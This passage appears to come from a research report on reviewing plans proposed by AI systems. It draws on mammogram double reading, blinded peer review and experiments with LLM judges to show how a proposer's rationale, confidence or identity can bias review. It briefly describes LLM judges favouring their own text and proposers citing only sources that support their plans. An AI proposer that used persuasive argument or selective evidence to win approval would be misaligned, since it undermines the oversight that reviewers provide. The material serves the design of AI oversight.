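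Reviewers should cite evidence for their objections too. When Kumar and colleagues numbered the sentences of the source and required the judge to cite one for each complaint, false alarms fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per sound answer, and the judge found almost as many errors as before. Such a rule might have exposed the five cases in Shahriar and colleagues' study in which GPT 5.2 rejected code for a flaw that wasn't there.

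Citations seem to help people too. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered yes-or-no factual questions after seeing an AI answer that was wrong half the time. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to three sources, and some with both.

| What people saw | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
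| The answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| The answer and an explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.2 | −0.9 |
| The answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| The answer, an explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.1 | −0.8 |

The first two values of d′ are negative because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong on their own. Explanations mostly made people more willing to agree with the AI, while sources made them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But even with sources, people accepted 68% of the wrong answers, and they opened a source only about 28% of the time. Sources also made people more confident in their final answers when the AI was wrong. A citation that nobody opens may make a bad plan look well researched, which is a good reason to have software check every citation.

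These sources were real and mostly accurate, so opening one could expose a wrong answer. A proposer that chooses its own citations will tend to choose ones that support its plan, so the benefit to a plan reviewer may be smaller.

It makes sense for the reviewer to act on a proposer's doubt without proof but to ask for evidence before relying on an assurance. Suppose the proposer writes, without evidence, that some program might still need the old copy. If the reviewer believes this and it's false, the result is a longer search of the logs or another month of storage. If the reviewer believes an equally unsupported assurance that no program needs the copy, and that is false, the customer database could be lost.

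## Independent double reading of mammograms

If facts help reviewers and a proposer's verdict can mislead them, one solution is to show a second reviewer all the evidence but hide the first reviewer's conclusion. Many breast-screening programmes do this. Two radiologists read the same mammograms (X-ray images of the breast), and each decides whether to clear the woman or recall her for further tests. The second reader can't see the first reader's decision in blinded double reading, but can in non-blinded double reading.

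Programmes also need a rule for when the two readers disagree. Some recall every woman whom either reader wants to recall. Others use arbitration, in which a third reader decides, or a consensus meeting, in which several readers review the images together. Public Health England's *Clinical guidance for breast cancer screening assessment* calls arbitration the gold standard but notes that services do it in different ways.

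Clearing a woman who has cancer corresponds to approving a bad plan, and recalling a healthy woman corresponds to rejecting a good one. The miss rate, the share of women with cancer who are cleared, is 100% minus the sensitivity.

### Rules for settling disagreement

Suppose each reader misses 20% of cancers and recalls 4% of healthy women, and that their errors are independent. The figures are invented, but they show how much depends on the rule:

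| Rule | Cancers missed | Healthy women recalled |
|---|---|---|
| One reader decides | 20% | 4% |
| Recall if either reader wants to | 4% | 7.8% |
| Recall only if both want to | 36% | 0.2% |
| A third, equally good reader settles disagreements | 10.4% | 0.5% |

The first two-reader rule reduces misses but increases false alarms, and the second does the opposite. Arbitration reduces both errors, even though the third reader is no better than the others. Real readers tend to find the same images difficult, so their errors are correlated and the gains are smaller than with independent errors, as the joint-miss formula for two checks implies.

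Records from English screening are consistent with this. *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) covers 805,206 women at 33 centres that used arbitration. The first reader wanted to recall 4.76% of the women, and at least one of the two readers wanted to recall 6.19%. After arbitration, the centres recalled 4.08%, fewer than the first reader alone would have. The second reader was the only one to spot 627 of the 7,055 cancers the centres found (8.9%). Before arbitration, the second reader added about 18 proposed recalls for each extra cancer.

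Those extra cancers tended to be smaller and of lower grade than the rest, so some might never have harmed the women who had them. The comparison with a single reader is also hypothetical, since a radiologist who knows that nobody else will read the mammogram may read it differently.

Arbitration can also dismiss a correct warning, and cancers missed this way don't appear in a count of those found at screening. Some turn up later as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* covers 487,118 screenings in Norway, where readers settle disagreements by consensus. Of the 911 interval cancers, 117 were in women whom the programme had considered recalling but then cleared. Some of those tumours may have developed after the screening, or in a different place from the one that had worried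 a reader.

Recalling only the women whom both readers had flagged would have been much worse. It would have missed 697 of the 3,024 cancers found at screening, or 23%. A lone objection is still weaker evidence than a shared one, since about 8% of the women recalled after a split reading had cancer, compared with 21% of those recalled after both readers had flagged them.

### Hiding the first verdict

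In *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (2021), Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues found only one earlier study that directly compared blinded and non-blinded reading in a screening programme. It covered 87,487 screenings in the south of the Netherlands from 2009 to 2011. The programme alternated between the two methods each month, which makes the groups of women fairly comparable. It recalled every woman the readers disagreed about.

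Blinded reading caught 83% of cancers and non-blinded reading 76%, a statistically significant difference. Blinded reading also raised the recall rate from 2.8% to 3.3%. For every 1,000 women, it would find 0.9 more cancers at screening (7.4 against 6.5), though that difference could be due to chance. It would also leave 0.6 fewer interval cancers and lead to 4.4 more recalls.

The Dutch team later asked a third radiologist to settle the disagreements in 84,927 of these screenings, to estimate what arbitration would have done. The d′ and c in the last two columns are calculated from their results, and a lower c here means that the readers cleared more women:

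| Second reader | Disagreements | Women recalled | Cancers caught | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded | Always recall | 3.4% | 83.2% | 2.9 | −0.5 |
| Blinded | Third reader decides | 2.2% | 76.0% | 2.9 | −0.7 |
| Non-blinded | Always recall | 2.8% | 76.0% | 2.7 | −0.7 |
| Non-blinded | Third reader decides | 2.3% | 72.7% | 2.7 | −0.8 |

Hiding the first reader's verdict from the second improved the pair's ability to tell cancers from healthy images, whichever rule settled disagreements. Arbitration left that ability about the same but made the pair more lenient. Blinded reading with arbitration caught the same share of cancers as non-blinded reading without arbitration, but recalled 22 women per 1,000 instead of 28.

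The gap in d′ is modest and comes from one region, and the third reader's decisions had no consequences for any patient. But the explanation for the gap is plausible. Second readers who could see the first verdict contradicted it much less often, so the programme lost some of the benefit of having two readers. Disagreements led to 57% of recalls with blinded reading and 29% with non-blinded reading. *Trends in the pre-operative diagnosis and surgical management of axillary lymph node metastases* records that the southern Dutch region it studied switched to blinded reading in 2015.

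Cooper and colleagues then compared the two methods in a much larger group of 1,119,191 women at 43 English centres, all of which arbitrated disagreements. The second reader was blinded for 34% of the women. Among women at their first screening whom the first reader wanted to recall, blinded second readers agreed 69.8% of the time and non-blinded ones 74.7%. If non-blinded readers copied the recall in a share w of these cases and otherwise judged as blinded readers did, w is about 0.16, well below the 0.37 to 0.60 estimated earlier for radiologists who saw a suggestion they believed came from an AI system.

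When the first reader cleared the woman, seeing that verdict made no difference. Second readers recalled 2.3% of these women either way.

If the second reader copies a mistaken recall, there is no disagreement to send to arbitration, and a healthy woman has to come back for tests. Centres with blinded second readers recalled slightly fewer women (3.96% against 4.16%), and a slightly higher proportion of those recalled had cancer (22.1% against 20.6%). Sensitivity was nearly identical, at 82.4% with blinding and 82.6% without.

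Even these small benefits may not come from blinding. First readers also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blinded, by 0.26 percentage points compared with 0.45 for second readers. Seeing the other verdict can't explain this, because the first reader decides before the second. Centres that choose blinding may have more experienced staff, although Cooper and colleagues found a similar difference in recalls at six centres that used both methods.

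The Dutch results suggest that second readers miss more cancers when they see that the first reader cleared a mammogram, but the English results suggest that they don't. This question matters most for plan review. One possible reason for the difference is the rule for disagreements. A Dutch reader who contradicted a clearance sent the woman to hospital on that judgment alone, while an English reader only sent her to arbitration. Readers may be more willing to disagree when someone else will check their objection, but neither study tested this.

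According to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, the second reader in Scottish screening starts out blinded to the first reader's opinion but can choose to look at it. This resembles staged disclosure, except that the reader decides when to look.

### AI systems in the pair

Researchers have now tested several ways of adding an AI system to the readers. The designs differ in what the radiologist learns from the AI system, and when:

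| Trial | What the radiologist sees | When |
|---|---|---|
| MASAI, Sweden | A risk score for the whole examination | Throughout the reading |
| MASAI, Sweden | Marks on suspicious areas | At the end of the reading |
| ScreenTrustCAD, Sweden | The AI system's findings | At the consensus meeting |
| PRAIM, Germany | An alert that the examination looks suspicious | After the radiologist has judged it normal |

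The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. The AI system scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, report that radiologists detected 338 cancers in the AI-supported group and 262 in the other group. The numbers of false alarms were almost the same (772 and 765), and the AI-supported group required 44% fewer readings.

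Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it. Specificity, the share of healthy women the programme cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. These rates give a d′ of about 3.0 with AI support and 2.8 without it.

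Interval cancers occurred in 1.55 of every 1,000 women screened with AI support and 1.76 of every 1,000 screened without it. The difference could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The result still meets the trial's standard of ruling out an increase of more than 20%.

The trial's designers deliberately showed radiologists the risk score, knowing it would bias them. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues explain in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an early safety analysis of the first 80,000 women, that they wanted to take advantage of this bias. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms on low-scoring examinations and miss fewer cancers on high-scoring ones. In plan-review terms, the reviewer should be lenient where bad cases are rare and strict where they are common.

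This makes sense because the score predicted risk very well. Radiologists found 6 cancers among the 30,464 examinations scored from 1 to 7, and 136 among the 490 that the system rated in the highest 1%.

The radiologists were told to recall women in that highest group unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, but over the whole trial they recalled only 38.9% of them, so they didn't simply obey the score. They may have learned from experience that even a high score is usually a false alarm. Lång and colleagues took the unchanged rate of false alarms as a sign that AI support hadn't caused harmful automation bias. But that rate can only reveal unnecessary recalls. A radiologist who trusts a low score too much will miss cancers, which show up in the count of interval cancers, so the 2026 results are much better evidence on this question.

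MASAI is still weak evidence for informed review. The AI system changed both how many radiologists read each examination and what they saw, and no group of radiologists worked with the score hidden. The comparison group may also have been easy to beat, because double reading in this part of Sweden is non-blinded, so second readers in both groups could see the first reader's assessment. AI support raised sensitivity by nearly 7 percentage points, about as much as blinding the second reader did in the Dutch study. The two programmes followed different rules, so this doesn't show that blinding would do as well as AI support, and nobody has compared the two directly.

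The way MASAI showed the AI's marks resembles staged disclosure, because radiologists were supposed to read the images before turning the marks on. But they didn't have to record a verdict first, so the trial can't show how often the marks changed their minds.

ScreenTrustCAD kept the AI system and the radiologists apart for longer. Two radiologists and the AI system each read the same 55,581 women's mammograms. If the AI system's score was above a threshold, the case went to a consensus meeting, where the radiologists could see its findings. AuntMinnie gives the number of cancers that each combination would have detected:

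| Readers | Cancers detected |
|---|---|
| AI system alone | 246 |
| Two radiologists | 250 |
| One radiologist and the AI system | 261 |
| Two radiologists and the AI system | 269 |

One radiologist and the AI system together found 11 more cancers than two radiologists did, although the system alone found slightly fewer. That is what one would expect if the system shares fewer errors with a radiologist than a second radiologist does. The counts leave out cancers that both radiologists and the system missed, so they can't give the sensitivity of any combination.

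PRAIM's alert appears only after a mammogram has been read as normal, so it can prompt a recall but can't cancel one, which means it can reduce misses but not false alarms. A company could treat a proposer's rationale similarly. The reviewer would judge the plan without seeing the rationale. Only after an approval, a separate program would search the rationale for admissions and show them to the reviewer. In the earlier example of staged disclosure, the last stage exposed 6 more bad plans, but it risked reviewers reversing correct rejections because of the rationale's assurances. This kind of alert would expose the same 6 plans without that risk, provided the program recognised the admissions.

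### From mammograms to plans

In double reading, both readers see the same images, and blinding hides only the first reader's verdict from the second. The results are good evidence for hiding statements like "this plan is safe" from a reviewer. They don't show whether to hide a remark that an unfamiliar program connects to the old server once a month, because a first reader's verdict contains no such facts.

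The first reader also has no stake in the second reader's decision, and wants to know if the first judgment was wrong. An AI proposing a plan needs the reviewer's approval and can write several paragraphs arguing for the plan. If seeing a disinterested colleague's bare verdict makes a second reader less likely to disagree, seeing an interested party's well-argued case may have a larger effect, so the Dutch figures could understate the benefit of blind review.

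Another difference is that first readers in the English data wanted to recall about 5% of women, so their verdicts carried some information, whereas a proposer recommends every plan it submits. Every rejection by the reviewer is therefore a split decision, and a company has to decide whether one objection stops the plan or whether a third party can overrule it.

The Dutch results help with that choice. With blinded reading, arbitration lowered sensitivity by 7.2 percentage points and the false-alarm rate by about 1.1 points. If arbitration had the same effect on plan review, and 50 of 1,000 plans were bad, it would save about 11 good plans from rejection and let through 3 or 4 more bad ones. That is worthwhile only if approving a bad plan does less harm than about 3 wrong rejections. In Dutch screening, where only about 9 women in 1,000 had cancer, the break-even point was about 16 false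 alarms per missed cancer.

A company could therefore let a third reviewer, ideally one who also hasn't read the proposer's case, overrule an objection to the steps of the database migration that anyone can undo. A single objection should be enough to stop the deletion, because a mistake there is 100 times as bad as a needless delay.

A recall, however, only sends the woman for more tests, and in most of these programmes between a fifth and a third of recalled women turn out to have cancer. A reviewer could likewise object to the deletion without being sure that the plan is bad. They would only need to be worried enough to ask the user whether the old copy can be deleted, or to have someone search a full year of connection logs.

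## What hiding identity and confidence does

Besides the proposer's reasons, a company can hide from a reviewer which model wrote the plan and the model's stated confidence in it. Neither is an argument, so showing them may seem harmless. Many scientific journals hide authors' names, so journals have tested how seeing an author's name affects reviewers.

In single-blind peer review, the reviewer knows who wrote the paper, but the author doesn't know who reviewed it. In double-blind review, neither knows who the other is. Either way, the reviewer reads the whole paper, including all the arguments for its conclusions. In this report's terms, double-blind review is informed review with the author's name removed. Trials of double-blind review can therefore measure how an author's name affects the verdict, but not how the arguments affect it.

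### Famous names and unknown ones

The 2017 conference on Web Search and Data Mining (WSDM) assigned each paper to four reviewers, two who could see the authors' names and two who couldn't. *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) analysed the reviews of 500 papers. It used the blinded reviewers' scores to measure each paper's quality, then checked whether the names still affected the other two reviewers.

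When reviewers could see the names, a famous author multiplied a paper's odds of a positive score by 1.63, an author from a top university by 1.58, and an author from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo! or Facebook by 2.10. If a paper had a 30% chance of a positive score, an author from one of those companies would raise it to about 47%. The two groups of reviewers gave about the same scores on average, so the names shifted approval from some authors to others without making reviewers more lenient overall.

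Some of this may not be bias. Two blinded reviewers of the same paper agreed only weakly (a correlation of 0.38), so their scores are a noisy measure of quality. If famous authors write better papers and the blinded scores capture only part of the difference, the rest will look like favouritism in the analysis. Reviewers also bid for the papers they wanted to review. Those who saw names bid for fewer papers, 19.9 on average against 24.9 for blinded reviewers, and favoured papers from top universities and companies.

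In an older test, recounted by Tomkins and colleagues, Peters and Ceci resubmitted 12 published papers to the journals that had printed them, under invented names from obscure institutions. Editors and reviewers recognised three, and the journals rejected eight of the other nine. This test had a worse problem, because nobody resubmitted papers under the original names for comparison. Peer review is so inconsistent that some would probably have been rejected anyway. A later experiment at a machine learning conference suggested that a second committee would accept only 38–64% of the papers the first had accepted.

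Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, avoided these problems by sending one real, unpublished finance paper to many reviewers. Its authors were Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university. Reviewers saw Smith's name, Inoua's name or no name. The cleanest comparison uses the 313 reports from reviewers who didn't know the author when they agreed to review:

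| Author shown on the paper | Reports | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobel laureate | 102 | 22.6% | 58.8% |
| None | 110 | 48.2% | 23.6% |
| Little-known author | 101 | 65.4% | 9.9% |

Reviewers who saw Smith's name even gave higher ratings to the figures and tables, which were the same in every version.

If Smith's name had the same effect on verdicts about good and bad papers, it lowered the criterion c by about 0.7 compared with no name, nearly twice the average drop of 0.39 that plain justifications caused in the JUPE judges. Verdicts on a single paper can't test that assumption, because they can't show whether a name also changes how well reviewers tell good papers from bad ones (d′).

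Some of that leniency could be sensible, since a laureate's papers may well be better than average. Signal detection theory gives the best value of c:

c = (1/d′) × ln[(π/(1 − π)) × (cost of a miss/cost of a false rejection)]

π is again the share of bad cases. For a reviewer with a d′ of 2, lowering c by 0.7 is right if the odds that a paper is bad are about a quarter as high for the laureate. For a reviewer with a d′ of 1, it is enough for the odds to be about half as high. A reviewer who is worse at judging the work should therefore rely more on the author's record.

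A company can do this calculation for its proposers without telling the reviewer anything. Suppose 10% of one model's plans have turned out bad and 2% of another's. With a d′ of 2, the best c is about 0.85 lower for the better model, and the company can make that adjustment by changing how many "probably approve" verdicts it accepts. If it shows the reviewer the model's name instead, the reviewer will apply its own impression of that model, which may have little to do with the model's record.

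### Trials with weaker results

From 2019 to 2022, the journal *Functional Ecology* randomly showed or hid the authors' names on each research paper it received, and 1,432 of them went to reviewers. *Double-anonymous review is an effective way of combating status bias* (Fox, 2023) describes the trial, which Fox ran with two colleagues. Authors from wealthy countries got higher scores when reviewers knew who they were. Authors from poorer countries got similar scores either way, so unlike Huber and colleagues, Fox found no penalty for low status. Hiding names also didn't change how women's papers fared compared with men's.

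In surveys, about 60% of the reviewers who weren't shown names said they knew or suspected who the authors were, and 90% of their guesses were at least partly right. Hiding the names still removed most of the advantage. Perhaps guessing who wrote a paper influences reviewers less than seeing the names does.

Hiding names also made reviewers harsher on average. *Double-blind peer review affects reviewer ratings and editor decisions* (2022), the abstract and data from the same trial, reports lower ratings and fewer invitations to revise. A trial of 1,200 grant applications at the US National Institutes of Health may have had a similar result. Nakamura, Mann and colleagues (2021), in *An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers*, found that removing identifying details made it harder, but not impossible, for reviewers to guess features of the applicant's identity.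 Taffe (2021), in *Blinding peer review*, reports that redaction closed only part of the gap between white and Black applicants, while *Racial inequity in grant funding from the US National Institutes of Health* reports that Black applicants' scores didn't improve. If both are right, the gap narrowed because white applicants' scores got worse.

*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a meta-analysis of randomised trials at biomedical journals, found no clear effect of hiding names on the quality of reviews. Hiding names multiplied the odds that reviewers recommended rejection by 0.77, but the 95% interval runs from 0.39 to 1.50, so the true effect could be a decrease or an increase. An average over all authors can also miss a real effect. At WSDM, average scores were about the same with and without names, even though names changed which papers reviewers liked.

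The trials also differ on which authors benefit. In a study of 1,498 papers at the *American Economic Review*, Rebecca Blank found that authors from mid-ranked institutions did better when reviewers saw their names, while authors from top- and bottom-ranked institutions did about as well either way.

A 2022 analysis in Information Matters found that hiding names reduced prestige bias less than one might hope and made reviewers of the same paper disagree more. The article treats the extra disagreement as a loss of reliability, but some of it could be useful in plan review. Two reviewers who both trust a famous name will agree, and will both be wrong if the name misleads them. Similarly, second readers in the Dutch screening programme disagreed with the first reader less often when they could see the first verdict.

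Whoever settles the disagreements can be biased too. *Editors Are Biased Too* (Srivastava, Bernardino and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the *Functional Ecology* data and argued for hiding authors' names from editors as well as reviewers. A company that hides the proposer's identity from its reviewer should probably also hide it from the third party who can overrule the reviewer.

### Revising a first verdict

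ITCS 2023, a conference on theoretical computer science, disclosed authors' names in stages. Reviewers submitted a review without knowing who the authors were, then saw the names and could revise it. Supporters of showing names say that an author's record helps reviewers judge a proof that is hard to check, and this arrangement let reviewers use that record after they had written a first review.

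*The role of author identities in peer review* (Shah, 2023) analysed 451 reviews whose first versions couldn't have been influenced by other reviews of the same paper. Reviewers changed their scores in 32 (7.1%), and the changes were not significantly related to the rank of the authors' institutions. The conference had no comparison group, and some reviewers would presumably have changed their scores anyway. Reviewers who had known the authors all along changed 5.5% of scores, and those who had no idea who the authors were changed 7.5%, so most of the changes probably had nothing to do with the names.

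Seeing the names may have changed how expert the reviewers considered themselves. Reviewers were slightly more likely to raise their self-rated expertise when the institution's rank fitted the verdict they had already given, though the rating changed in only 17 reviews. Similarly, a plan reviewer might become surer of an approval after reading that a leading model wrote the plan. That is a reason to record both the verdict and the reviewer's confidence before showing the names.

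Reviewers may have changed so few scores because the new information didn't matter to them, or because they anchored on their first score and adjusted it too little. Anchoring would be a serious problem for staged disclosure, since a reviewer who first approves the database plan might then fail to react to the billing program in the connection log.

Liu, Jecmen and colleagues tested this in *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (2023) with 108 researchers, most of them doctoral students. Each reviewed the same invented paper in a simulated conference. Its main result was an animated chart in which a score rose from 2.21 to 2.63. Half of the participants first saw the chart stuck on an early frame, with the score at only 2.23. After they submitted their reviews, the experimenter pretended to discover a technical fault, showed them the working chart and invited them to revise.

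The fault was well chosen because reviewers had no reason to penalize the authors for it, and the corrected paper was identical to the one the other half of them had seen from the start.

| | Overall score (1–10) | Score for the paper's evidence (1–4) |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the weak result, first scores | 5.52 | 1.91 |
| The same reviewers after the correction | 5.91 | 2.39 |
| Saw only the strong result | 6.04 | 2.35 |

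Liu and colleagues found no significant evidence of anchoring. Reviewers moved their evidence scores, which the fault affected most directly, to the level of the comparison group.

The overall scores are less conclusive. Reviewers closed about three-quarters of the gap, and 39 of the 54 didn't change their overall score. The 95% interval for the remaining difference, calculated from the published variances, runs from about 0.7 points below the comparison group to 0.4 above it. The original gap was only 0.5 points, so substantial anchoring remains possible. Liu and colleagues also warn that their sample may have been too small, because scores varied more than they had expected.

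This is mildly good news for staged plan review. The reviewers received an objective correction, much like a connection log, and most of the evidence suggests that they used it. But they only had the chance to raise a score that had been too low, while the dangerous case in plan review is when a reviewer has approved a plan and must withdraw the approval. They also revised in private. Liu et al. suggest that reviewers might defend their first opinion more when colleagues can see it, and an engineer who has to explain a reversal to a manager might do the same.

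In real conferences, reviewers seldom change their scores after authors reply. At a large machine learning conference in 2016, scores changed in 9.8% of reviews, but reviewers took part in the discussion for only about a third of reviews. Some scores may have stayed the same because the reviewer never read the reply, not because of anchoring.

Participants in Oberlader and Verschuere's experiment on reoffending scores had the opposite problem and gave up a correct score too easily. Together, the two experiments suggest that recording a first verdict does fairly little to stop people from changing it. Staged disclosure probably won't keep reviewers from correcting a mistake, but it won't protect a correct verdict either unless there are limits on revision.

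### When the author is a model

A company that uses one model as both proposer and reviewer has it review its own work, which scientists don't normally do. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could tell their own unlabelled text from other text better than chance. Training models to recognise their own text better increased their preference for it in proportion.

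A model might favour its own text without recognising it. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka et al., 2024) found that LLM judges rated text they found predictable higher than humans did, whether or not the judges had written it. A model's own text is usually predictable to it. If predictability explains the bias, a judge would also favour text from a similar model.

These experiments used older models, so the effect could be much larger or smaller in current ones. But if either explanation is right, hiding the proposer's name won't remove the preference, because the style remains. A plan written as a list of commands has less style than one written in paragraphs, so a blind reviewer may show less of this preference. Using a reviewer from another company may also help, although *Agreement Overstates Evidence* suggests the two models could still share many errors.

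A company can measure the preference directly by giving the reviewer good and bad plans from the reviewer's own model and from a different one, without naming the models, and calculating d′ and c for each group. If the reviewer favours its own model's plans, c will be lower for them. A lower d′ would be worse, because it would mean the reviewer has more trouble finding its own model's mistakes, and making it stricter wouldn't fix that.

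Human reviewers may also favor work they know a person wrote. Zhang and Gosline (2023), in *Human favoritism, not AI aversion*, had people rate advertising and campaign texts by professional writers and by ChatGPT. Learning that a person had written a text raised its ratings, while learning that AI was involved didn't lower them. A reviewer who handles only AI plans has no human plans to favor. But if engineers and AI agents submit plans to the same queue, the engineers' plans could get an easier review, and hiding the author would then make the AI's plans look relatively better.

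### What a stated 90% is worth

A proposer's confidence, unlike its name, is in principle information about the particular plan. Suppose a reviewer has studied the copying step of the database plan and thinks it has a 70% chance of working, while the proposer's stated confidence is 90%. The reviewer's odds are 7 to 3 and the proposer's are 9 to 1. Multiplying them gives 21 to 1, or a chance of about 95%.

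This calculation assumes the proposer is calibrated, meaning it is right 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. If it is right only 60% of those times, the true odds are 3 to 2, and the result is 3.5 to 1, or about 78%.

It also assumes that the proposer and the reviewer make independent errors, and that such a step is as likely to fail as to work before anyone looks at it. The table shows how much each assumption matters:

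| Assumption about the proposer's 90% | Calculation of the odds | Chance that the step works |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated and independent | 7/3 × 9 = 21 | 95% |
| Right only 60% of the time | 7/3 × 1.5 = 3.5 | 78% |
| Calibrated, but half of its evidence is evidence the reviewer has already used | 7/3 × √9 = 7 | 88% |
| Calibrated and independent, but 95% of such steps work | 7/3 × 9 ÷ 19 = 1.1 | 53% |

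In the bottom row, two fairly confident opinions combine to give a probability near 50% because both are below the usual success rate. If 95% of copying steps work, a reviewer who says 70% has found something worrying, and so has a proposer who says 90%. Two independent worries should make everyone more worried. Dividing by 19, the odds that a typical step works, keeps the calculation from counting the usual success rate twice. A reviewer who reads "90% sure" as reassurance could therefore raise their estimate when they should lower it.

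Whether any of this changes the decision depends on how many times worse a miss is than a false rejection. A reviewer should approve a plan when the odds that it is good are higher than that number. With the reviewer's judgment alone, the odds for the copying step are 2.3 to 1. Learning that a calibrated proposer is 90% confident raises them to 21 to 1, which changes the decision only when a miss is between 2.3 and 21 times as bad as a false rejection. For the deletion, a miss is 100 times as bad, so even if the reviewer and the proposer were as confident in it as in the copying step, the proposer's confidence would not justify approving it.

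Calibration isn't enough to make a model's confidence useful to a reviewer. If 95% of a model's plans are good and it gives 95% confidence for every one, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help anyone find the bad 5%. To help, the confidence has to be lower for bad plans than for good ones.

A company can check calibration by recording each plan's stated confidence and its outcome. Fifty plans would be enough to tell a proposer that is right 90% of the time from one that is right 60% of the time, but high confidence takes much longer to check. To be reasonably sure that "99%" means a failure rate below 1%, the company would need about 300 such plans with no failures. For irreversible steps, it would have to learn the outcomes on a copy of the system.

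### How models state confidence and how reviewers read it

Studies usually find that models are overconfident. In 2024, Wei and colleagues at OpenAI introduced SimpleQA, a collection of short factual questions, and asked models to state their confidence in each answer. Answers with higher confidence were more often right, so the stated confidence was somewhat informative, but the models were right considerably less often than they claimed. Current models may be better calibrated, but calibration on trivia is weak evidence of calibration on migrations, so a company would have to test its proposer on its own kind of plan anyway.

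People respond to expressions of doubt. Kim and colleagues (2024) studied 404 people who answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and answered the questions more accurately, though they still accepted some wrong answers. Less personal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect, so phrasing can change people's verdicts even when the level of doubt is the same.

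Language-model judges also respond to how confidently an answer is worded. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) compared verdicts on answers with and without words that express certainty or doubt. These words affected every judge tested, including GPT-4o, and the judges tended to mark answers down for expressing doubt even though the content was equally correct.

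A judge that marks plans down for expressed doubt would treat an honest proposer worse than an overconfident one. Doubt can be a good reason to mark a plan down, but if a cautious model says "I think" before everything, the phrase carries no information, and the judge rejects good plans because of how they are worded.

Numbers can mislead reviewers as well, as earlier scores did with language-model judges and random similarity scores did with people comparing faces.

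A company can hide the proposer's own statement of confidence and still give the reviewer the information in it. When the model states 95% confidence, a program can look up how its earlier 95% claims turned out and show the reviewer the result after the first verdict, for example "170 of the last 200 plans with this rating succeeded". The program should also show the success rate for all similar plans, or the reviewer might repeat the mistake in the bottom row of the table.

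Reviewers should see the proposer's doubts about particular facts, even if its overall confidence is hidden, because those doubts show what to check. If the proposer writes that it isn't sure whether any monthly program uses the old server, the reviewer should see that statement. Replacing it with "80% confident" would leave out which fact is in doubt.

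## Which safeguards work when the rationale is shown

A reviewer who reads the proposer's doubts about the billing program will usually read the proposer's assurances too. A company can warn the reviewer about the rationale, show it only after they have judged the plan, or have someone argue against the plan.

Each of these safeguards can make a reviewer stricter, but so can a higher approval threshold, which requires almost no time or money. A safeguard that requires time or money should also raise d′, the reviewer's ability to tell good plans from bad ones.

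### Warnings

Cai and colleagues, whose JUPE judges accepted more wrong answers when explanations came with them, tried five safeguards on ten of those judges. Each was a single sentence added to the judge's instructions. These are the averages when the judges read persuasive explanations, with d′ and c calculated from the averages:

| What the judge received | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ | c |
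|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 40.2% | 22.5% | 0.51 | −0.50 |
| An explanation, no safeguard | 24.4% | 11.3% | 0.52 | −0.95 |
| An instruction to be conservative about accepting answers | 30.4% | 14.3% | 0.55 | −0.79 |
| An instruction to work out its own answer first | 27.5% | 13.3% | 0.51 | −0.86 |
| A warning that the explanation may bias it | 25.3% | 11.7% | 0.53 | −0.93 |
| A warning that the explanation may be persuasive | 25.2% | 11.2% | 0.55 | −0.94 |
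| An instruction to summarise the explanation first | 24.2% | 11.8% | 0.49 | −0.94 |

The two warnings had almost no effect. Asking the judges to be conservative recovered about a third of the strictness they had lost, but it also made them reject more right answers. d′ stayed near 0.5 throughout. The results were similar when the judges read chains of thought.

Cai and colleagues report that telling the judges to be conservative raised their rejection rate for wrong answers by six percentage points, a relative increase of 25%. Two small Gemma models accounted for about three-quarters of that gain, and the other eight judges improved by only about 2 points on average. Gemma 3-12B went from rejecting 26% of wrong answers to 49%, but also from rejecting 10% of right answers to 25%. Its d′, which measures how well it distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, stayed at 0.64, so the instruction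 only made it about as strict as it was without explanations. InternVL3.5-8B rejected slightly fewer wrong answers when told to be conservative.

People may not respond to warnings any better, since most of the fingerprint experts changed their verdicts despite instructions to ignore the Madrid story.

### Working out an answer first

Telling judges to solve the question first helped Gemini 3 Flash the most. It answers 74% of JUPE's questions correctly on its own, the highest share of the 14 judges. With the instruction, it rejected 37% of the wrong answers instead of 31%, while rejecting almost no more of the right ones, so its d′ rose from about 1.1 to 1.3. GPT-5.4 mini gained only 1.5 points. It had written the answers it was judging, so it probably repeated many of its mistakes when it tried to solve the questions.

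One would expect this if solving the task first helps only a reviewer who can do it and makes different mistakes from the proposer. A second copy of the proposer reviewing the database plan might draft the same migration, with the same deletion at the end, and take the match as confirmation.

JUPE is a weak test of judging first, though, because the explanation was already in the prompt when the judge read the instruction to ignore it temporarily, and these judges had little room to reason. In staged disclosure, the reviewer would give a verdict before seeing the rationale.

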